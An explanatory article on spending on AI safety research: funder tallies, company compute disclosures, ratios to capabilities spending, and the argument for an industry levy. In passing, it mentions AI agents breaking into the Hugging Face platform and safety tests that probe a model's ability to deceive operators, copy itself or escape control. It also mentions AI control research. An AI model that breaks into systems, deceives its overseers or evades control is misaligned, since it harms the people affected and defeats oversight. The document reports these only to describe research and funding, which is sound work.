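# How much is spent on AI safety research, and whether levies on AI companies should fund it

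## Who pays for AI safety research and what the estimates count

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Charitable foundations, AI companies, governments and universities all fund some of it, but none of them publishes a total for the whole field. Since 2017, forum writers, funders and analysts have tried to estimate that total and compare it with capabilities spending, the money spent on making AI systems more powerful. Some writers conclude from these estimates that frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, should pay a levy to fund independent safety work. The estimates differ widely, mostly because they include different things.

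### What the research is and what it costs

A good deal of safety research is testing. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the science ministry, DSIT, describes the planned tests. Some measure whether a model could help an attacker, for instance with a chemical or biological weapon. In others, researchers attack a model's safeguards to see how easily a determined user could get past them. The institute also planned to look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Other researchers work on remedies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, studies "AI control", which means ways of getting useful work from a model while limiting the damage it could do if it were working against its users.

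The money goes on salaries, computing power and overheads such as offices and administration. Computing is a large expense because researchers run big models many times, and sometimes retrain them, on rented chips or through paid access to a company's system. An early tally, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), very loosely estimated that a safety researcher at an AI company cost $300,000, including overheads and computing. It also warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much but might not do more useful work. Dollar totals, in this and every later estimate, therefore rise with the cost of researchers as well as with the amount of research. The largest philanthropic funder now encourages the groups it supports to consider bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, according to Coefficient Giving's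 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), so some of the recent growth in spending probably comes from higher prices.

### Four sources of money

Philanthropy is the most visible source of money for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives the field far more than any other foundation and publishes a database of its grants. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mostly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also publishes its grant recommendations.

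These lists are incomplete. Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, publishes the most detailed guide to them, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its November edition notes that Coefficient Giving's database lacks a $160 million grant that the funder announced in July to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Existing entries also change. Within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Other funders publish much less. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them.

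Outsiders know least about what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports and could not separate out staff costs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including their published safety research and support for outside researchers, but none of the indicators covers spending. Anthropic registered its shares for sale in October with its *Form S-1* (2026), so American law requires it to publish audited accounts, but accounting rules do not require it to report safety research separately.

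Companies also give in kind, and these contributions are hard to value. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a planned British laboratory that will apply AI to biological threats. A credit's face value can be well above what it costs the company to run the model. Using AI to detect pathogens also may not count as AI safety research.

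Government money appears in public budgets, usually listed by institution. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, but cautioned that such figures are a guide and may differ from final spending. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The line with that figure gives no number of years, so the amount cannot be added directly to an annual total.

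University research is the hardest to sort. A computer scientist who works on proving that a program meets its specification may produce something valuable for AI safety without using the phrase. AI Impacts left out this kind of work because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to find. Much of what universities spend on AI safety also comes from other funders. AI Forge, a program of two American government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Adding university budgets to lists of government and foundation grants would count such awards twice. Universities themselves contribute mostly professors' paid time, students and buildings, which they do not label by topic.

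### The choices that move every total

Estimates of spending on AI safety depend on how broadly they define safety. AI Impacts counted organizations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe. Britain's DSIT defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", and included psychological, social and economic harms. A study of racial bias in a chatbot's answers would count under DSIT's definition but not under AI Impacts'. A single funder's budget can also mix narrow and broad safety work. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program covers defenses against biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Only the work on models clearly belongs in a narrow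 total, and without a list of grants, outsiders can't tell how much of the $130 million goes to it.

**Field-building and policy.** Field-building means bringing people into the subject and helping them work together, through courses, fellowships, conferences and shared offices. It contributes to research only indirectly, by producing researchers. Coefficient Giving reports one combined figure for technical safety research, security and field-building. Some recipients also use the same funding for both research and field-building. FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists plans to double a team of 15 researchers, start a group on technical questions of governance, fund fellowships for more than 20 people a year and expand a series of workshops, but does not divide the sum among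 them. Because the field is small, the decision to count a single organization can change the total substantially. AI Impacts included the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, and estimated that it alone might account for more than a tenth of the field's spending in 2017.

**Commitments or disbursements.** A commitment is money promised in a given year, possibly for several years of work; a disbursement is money paid out in that year. For example, the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting that Manifund cites. Coefficient Giving counts commitments, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI.

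AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work was done. For one set of grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, it assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Commitments are a better guide to what funders have recently decided, while spending is a better guide to how much work is under way. When a field is growing fast, commitments are much higher than spending.

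Some funders give to other funders, so adding up all their grants counts some money twice. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has since made more than 1,200 small grants of its own. Manifund's table lists both organizations. It also lists Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which put about $2 million into that round. Manifund acknowledges the overlap but thinks it has little effect on the total. That seems right for 2026, when Manifund expects about $11 million in grants from BlueDot and $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. In 2017, when AI Impacts was adding up spending in a field of less than $7 million a year, one miscounted grant could matter a great deal. AI Impacts acknowledged that its total probably still included some double counting.

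An invented example shows how the last two choices combine. In January 2026 a foundation promises $30 million over three years to an intermediary, a charity that chooses and supervises research projects. That spring the intermediary promises the whole sum to one laboratory, on the same schedule. The laboratory receives $10 million a year and spends the money as it arrives.

| Year | Money the laboratory receives | New commitments, regrants removed | Every grant announced |
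|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 2027 | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| 2028 | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

The first two columns have the same three-year total but differ in every year. A reader who compared commitments in 2026 and 2027 would think the laboratory had lost its funding, even though its spending had not changed. All three columns are accurate records, but the third is wrong as a measure of research because it comes from copying the foundation's list and the intermediary's list into one spreadsheet. If half the laboratory's budget went on training courses, a tally that left out field-building would halve each figure, and the possible totals for 2026 would range from $5 million to $60 million.

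### Ways to make AI companies pay

An earmarked levy, or hypothecated tax, is a compulsory charge on an industry, with the proceeds reserved by law for a stated purpose. Here the purpose would be independent safety research, meaning that the companies being studied control neither its funding nor its publication. A general tax on the same companies might raise as much, but the money would go into the general budget, and the legislature would decide each year whether to spend any of it on safety research.

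A regulator's fee is also compulsory. It normally covers the cost of supervising whoever pays it, such as examining a license application or carrying out an inspection, and it need not fund research. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is publicly funded, and DSIT states that the institute is not a regulator.

Companies decide whether to contribute to a voluntary industry fund and how much. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, started one in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. It distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025. Manifund found no new recipients in 2026 and saw signs that the fund was winding down.

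A levy takes money from AI companies, while a tax credit reduces the tax of a company that spends on safety research and lets the company choose the research. Under a 20 percent credit, a company that spent $100 million on its own safety team would pay $20 million less in tax. Independent laboratories would get nothing unless the company hired them.

### The argument for a levy

The case for an earmarked levy runs in five steps.

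1. Spending on AI safety research is small beside capabilities spending.
2. It is too small, given the harm that advanced AI could do and what more research could do to prevent it.
3. The few who pay have interests or limits that distort the work. A company has a commercial stake in what its own safety team finds. A dominant foundation has its own view of which problems matter and only so many people to assess proposals; Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main thing holding it back.
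4. Voluntary money will not correct this. A company that pays for research everyone can use bears a cost that its competitors avoid, and donors can change their minds.
5. A compulsory earmarked charge would correct it, because every frontier AI company would have to pay and none of them would control how the money was spent.

The sections that follow test these steps in turn.

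## Counting grants: the community tallies from 2017 to 2026

The first tally, a 2017 survey by AI Impacts, estimated how much each organization doing AI safety research spent in a year. It included groups that described themselves as working on AI safety, or that people in the field named. If a group also worked on other subjects, the survey counted only part of its budget, in proportion to its projects. For companies, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety.

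This method gave totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a very loose forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all the work. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had some kind of safety program, but most were small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

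Later tallies mostly add up grants. There are far fewer funders than recipients, and several large funders publish grant databases, so a grant count is easier to make and repeat. Such a count misses research that isn't funded by grants, above all the work of AI companies' own safety teams.

### A count for 2024

One such count appears in a forum overview posted in July 2023 and updated in January 2025. It covers only research on risks from advanced AI, leaving out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. The figures come from relevant grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other funds. To avoid double counting, the overview subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. It counts each multi-year grant in full in the year it was awarded, so the yearly figures fluctuate.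 The total for 2024 was $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, or 57 percent.

A commenter had earlier projected $189 million for the same year.

| Item | Earlier projection for 2024 | Count from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80M | $63.6M |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20M | $13.2M |
| Future of Life Institute | $30M | $5M |
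| AI companies' own safety teams | $30M | left out |
| British government's Foundation Model Taskforce | $20M | left out |
| US National Science Foundation | $5M | $10M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2M | $4M |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | left out | $9.9M |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | left out | $3M |
| Smaller donors and platforms | $2M | $2.5M |
| Total | $189M | $111.2M |

The two totals differ by $78 million, and $50 million of that is because only the projection included company safety teams and the British taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce figure was a guess, because the commenter did not know how many years the government would take to spend the £100 million it had announced.

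Another $25 million comes from the Future of Life Institute, which had received a very large cryptocurrency donation. The commenter assumed that the institute could sell it for $300 million and would give the money away evenly over ten years. The overview estimated the institute's giving from the grant programs it had announced in 2024. The overview's lower figure looks closer to the truth, since Manifund finds only eight grants from the institute in 2025, totaling $7.08 million.

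The count probably has small errors. For example, it lists $10 million from the National Science Foundation, half the budget of a two-year program to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, so it may count some of that contribution twice.

### Checking the count against funders' own figures

The Open Philanthropy row is a bigger problem, because Coefficient Giving now puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million, more than two and a half times what the overview found in the funder's database. Using that figure raises the 2024 total to about $216 million and the funder's share to about 78 percent.

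Part of the $104 million difference must come from scope, because the overview was meant to count research on risks from advanced AI, while the funder's figure also covers security and field-building. But scope probably does not explain all of it, because the overview already includes some field-building. Its list of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants includes one to a mentorship program for new researchers.

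The other likely cause is a delay in adding grants to Coefficient Giving's public database. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work in August 2026 alone, but on November 1, according to Manifund, the two relevant funds in the database showed only $286.9 million for all of 2026. The overview used the same database within weeks of the end of 2024, when many of that year's grants were probably still missing. Coefficient Giving does not divide its $168 million by type of work, so outsiders can't say how much of the difference each cause explains. If scope explained all of it, the overview's 57 percent would still be correct for narrowly defined research.

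Coefficient Giving's share is probably lower than 78 percent, because that estimate was adjusted for only one funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now puts its 2024 giving at $41 million, about twice the total used in the overview. The overview also omits Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, so the amount missing for 2024 could be as much as about $30 million. If Longview directed $30 million and two-thirds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI safety, as in the overview, the 2024 total rises to about $260 million and Coefficient Giving's share falls to about 65 percent.

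### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* covers more funders than the overview did, including Longview. The November 2026 edition gives an amount for 2025 and an expected amount for 2026 for each funder. The evidence for the 2026 amounts varies widely.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Funder's statement |
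| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of first round |
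| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Projected from grants so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projected from grants so far |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left in the old fund |
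| Sum of the rows (Manifund prints no totals) | $566M | $1,852M | |

By these totals, Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will provide 54 percent in 2026. Its $409 million for 2025 comes from the public database and includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million would lower the 2025 total to about $508 million and the funder's share to 69 percent.

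The apparent tripling between the two years is less certain, because most of the 2025 column is money already given, while much of the 2026 column is targets. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no figure for 2025, although it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare, so its $100 million limit is too high as a figure for AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes fast grants to fill urgent gaps, has an expected total of $40 million in the bulletin, but the estimate for the same year in Manifund's other product, a grants database called Trace, is $25 million. Trace covers more than 800 funders, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of its subject labels and that its totals for funders that do not report are guesses.

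The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures in the table. Manifund started from the $130 million announced in the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* and assumed that more would follow before the end of the year. Without the foundation's $250 million, the expected total for 2026 drops to about $1.6 billion and Coefficient Giving's share rises to 62 percent. Most of the fall in Coefficient Giving's share since 2025 therefore depends on this estimate and on Longview's and Astralis's own targets.

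Even the largest row is hard to check because some grants are unpublished. Coefficient Giving's database lacks the $160 million for Resolution, the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total about $240 million, almost as much as the database shows for all of 2026. Double counting matters less so far, but the overlap may grow because Coefficient Giving handed its career grants program to BlueDot in September 2026, along with money to run it.

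### What reliance on a few donors has meant

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The forum overview estimates that the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, about 70 percent of the overview's figure for Open Philanthropy in all of 2023. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund shut down. Recipients lost the future grants they had hoped for, and many also had to return donations received after August 11 because the bankruptcy process reclaimed them. The overview therefore excludes grants made after the start of August.

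The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, although no donor had withdrawn and about $3.7 million remained. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many of the grants they most wanted to make created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. Grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics took disproportionate time. Other grantmakers had also begun to offer similar support. The fund had made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database shows only 20 for 2025. Losing a few part-time managers could affect a researcher without an employer as much as losing a donor.

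Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and about $0.9 million of the old fund's money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as a bet that much more philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organizations to use it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and $63.13 million in its main round in 2026. All of the growth came from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, so it did not make the field less dependent on that funder. Jaan Tallinn, who financed the fund's earlier rounds, is providing $34.10 million of the 2026 main round, and Moskovitz is providing $29.03 million. Moskovitz also agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

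A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down may still get a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose twelve part-time recommenders may like a project that Coefficient Giving's staff do not. But both funds would lose money at once if Moskovitz's wealth fell or his interests changed, and a count by funder doesn't show this dependence.

### Money from AI fortunes

New donors could reduce the field's reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna, and the richest potential donors made their money from AI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The figure closely follows an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff valued the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and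 Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion and assumed they would give away a tenth each year.

The $40 billion a year is a projection for all causes, and Berger presented it as one. Nobody has promised 2 percent of it to AI safety, but that share would be $800 million a year, more than the total of the bulletin's rows for 2025.

Anthropic's founders have made the clearest personal pledge. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven had promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. That would be roughly $21 billion, based on Forbes's estimate at the time of about $3.7 billion each. The estimate did not reflect the higher valuation Anthropic was reportedly discussing with investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November, which should in time make them easier to sell. But the pledge does not commit the founders to funding AI safety, and Fortune reported it alongside a warning from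 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about extreme concentrations of wealth.

Many Anthropic employees also plan to donate. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports one interviewee's view that recipients would be safer than the Future Fund's grantees were, because nobody could reclaim donations from shares that employees had legitimately earned, even if the AI industry collapsed. A collapse would still shrink what employees had not yet given.

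The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

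Most of that billion is for medical research and other programs unrelated to making AI models safer. For model safety, the OpenAI Foundation intends to support outside testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. Whether this work would be independent is debatable, because the foundation controls OpenAI and holds nearly all its wealth in the company's equity. It therefore has a financial interest in what researchers find about OpenAI's models.

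A related risk, according to TNW, is that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies, perhaps just when the public most wanted it. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, is funded by philanthropy. So far much of that money has come from Coefficient Giving, and therefore from a Facebook fortune. Some funders try to limit their financial ties to the industry. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving by default donates any equity it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

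### Governments and Nvidia

Manifund's table leaves out governments, although Britain's is among the largest funders. It planned to spend £66 million on its AI Security Institute in 2025/26, more than any 2025 entry in the table except Coefficient Giving's. At $1.30 to the pound, adding that amount would bring the 2025 total to about $650 million and lower Coefficient Giving's share from 72 to 63 percent. The comparison is rough, because the financial year starts in April and the institute does more than research. Money may not be the institute's only constraint, since Berger told an interviewer that the British and American institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

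The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the project's backers, but no one has published what each contributed. Adding the whole £27 million to the table would count some money twice, because the last two backers already have their own rows, and would mix government, company and charitable money in one figure.

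American public funding is harder to total. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, works with DARPA and the National Science Foundation on the university program AI Forge. The program's second round took proposals until November 6, 2026. The advertised amount is $1.5 million per award, but the bulletin doesn't report the number of awards or CAISI's budget. Ten awards would total $15 million, less than the $20 million that Manifund estimates for Schmidt Sciences this year.

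Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised in October 2026 to provide computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year. It would be a large addition for researchers who need to run big models, but they could not use it to hire anyone, and, as with model credits, the stated value may exceed the cost of providing it. It should be listed separately from cash grants, as a promise of future support.

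## Estimating what AI companies spend on safety and on capabilities

Grant counts leave out AI companies' own safety work, which outsiders have tried to estimate from salaries, headcounts and published papers. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed roughly how much of its research computing goes to safety. Estimates based on that one figure are higher than the older methods would give.

### Salaries, headcounts and papers

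The forum overview that counted grants for 2024 also contains a 2023 model of company spending on safety. The model multiplies the size of each company's safety team by an average salary, then doubles the result to cover other costs. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30 percent to a salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. The estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the startup Conjecture together is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

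The doubling was based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. Applying Redwood's ratio to the companies would have raised the estimate to about $53 million. Even that assumes safety researchers at OpenAI use no more computing per person than researchers at a nonprofit, so the author thought the estimate was probably too low. OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a method that starts from salaries now misses much more of the spending.

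Counting staff avoids having to guess their salaries. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people AI companies employ on safety and compared the investment to a rounding error. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the number working full-time on safety at about 373, or 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The xAI figure is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's finding of no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

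The 3.4 percent is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so the safety share of research staff must be higher. Mentat also objects that the count doesn't define safety work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might belong to a safety team at one company and a product team at another. Converting the headcount to dollars again requires guessing the cost per person. The 373 people would cost $112 million a year at the $300,000 each that AI Impacts assumed for 2017, and $373 million at $1 million each.

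*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) looked at publications instead. It covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probabilities to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The author suspected that the fall at Anthropic might only reflect its capabilities and product teams becoming more vocal.

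Commenters on a forum copy of the study pointed out that it had missed Anthropic's alignment blog, the only place the company publishes much of its safety research. Another commenter noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. The same commenter said that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, a problem that better data collection could not fix. A company that became more secretive about capabilities would therefore appear to be doing proportionally more safety research.

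A larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12 percent. That figure covers six universities as well as five companies, so it is not the companies' share. The study found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. Neither study weights papers by cost, so a short theoretical note counts as much as an experiment that used thousands of chips.

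### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' report on the company's registration statement, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same filing to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of computing spending in that half-year. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

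The safety share comes from a separate document, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development computing between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week and, Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can monitor such figures.

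Together, the two disclosures give a rough dollar amount. Epoch AI estimated that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025, and the filing suggests the share could have been about 73 percent in early 2026. If the July week was typical, safety computing cost Anthropic between $320 million and $390 million in six months, not counting salaries. By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to the field in all of 2025. The comparison is loose because Anthropic decides what counts as safety and one week may not represent the rest. But the estimate is about ten times what the 2023 model gave for four companies in a full year, so tallies that leave out company spending may now miss a large part of the total.

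Anthropic's figure cannot be used as an estimate for the other companies. xAI has almost no safety staff and presumably spends far less. Anthropic also has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, although the grades do not measure spending. On existential safety, the domain that covers research, no company scored higher than D+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which includes nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams.

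In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That August, Fortune (2024) quoted a former OpenAI researcher as saying that people focused on the safety of advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized."

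Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised share of its computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge was for a fifth of what the company had secured by 2023, not a fifth of each year's total. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 of them at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 20,000, or little more than 1 percent of the 2025 amount. The promise was larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

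Better records could settle some of these questions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the chip-hours, model and data behind every job it runs, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of computing. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut that large, but perhaps not to check a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

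### Comparing safety with capabilities spending

If the world spends $100 billion a year on AI capabilities and $250 million to $400 million on safety, it spends 250 to 400 times as much on capabilities. Those amounts are offered in support of a widely repeated claim that the ratio is 10,000 to 1. A ratio that high would require safety spending of only $10 million, roughly what AI Impacts forecast for 2017, or capabilities spending of at least $2.5 trillion.

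Even with correct arithmetic, safety spending can be divided by many different denominators. The table compares several, using the same safety total for each. That total is $1.85 billion, the sum of Manifund's rows for expected philanthropic giving in 2026.

| Spending compared with safety | Amount in 2026 | Ratio to $1.85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure worldwide | about $1,000 billion | 540 to 1 |
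| Half of that, as a limit on the five largest developers' share | $500 billion | 270 to 1 |
| All computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | about $70 billion | 38 to 1 |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | about $40 billion | 22 to 1 |

The top row comes from Epoch AI, which expects capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. This figure greatly overstates capabilities spending. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI teams at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Google devotes about half of its machine-learning computing to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements that its users see. The figure also includes the full price of chips that will run for several years, whereas safety grants mostly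 pay for salaries and other running costs. It omits the salaries of capabilities researchers, but computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses.

The $70 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic is their combined annual computing bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic's bill comes to about $20 billion if its spending stays at the second quarter's level of $5.56 billion per quarter for the rest of the year. That total is probably too low, because the bill had been doubling about every six months. Part of the $70 billion pays for answering customers' questions. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that research took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Counting half of OpenAI's bill and 73 percent of Anthropic's as research gives the $40 billion in the bottom row. Anthropic's share includes computing for free users,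 so the research figure may be smaller. Including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would raise it.

At the rates estimated above, Anthropic's safety computing would cost $700 million to $900 million over all of 2026. Counting that amount as safety spending instead of capabilities spending lowers the last ratio from 22 to 1 to about 15 to 1. The ratio within Anthropic's research computing, where both numbers come from the company's records, is about 16 to 1.

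These ratios don't show that safety research is underfunded. Training a frontier model may cost billions of dollars, while a researcher can sometimes spend only a few thousand to find flaws in its behavior. If companies doubled their spending on chips next year, every ratio in the table would double, but the amount of useful safety research that lacks funding might hardly change. It might also rise sharply if the new models were more dangerous or needed more testing. Showing a shortfall would require knowing how much harm another million dollars of research could prevent.

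Spending on safety and spending on capabilities overlap. OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which made the models both better behaved and more useful to customers. The ratio of safety to capabilities spending therefore depends partly on how such work is classified.

### How large a share has been proposed

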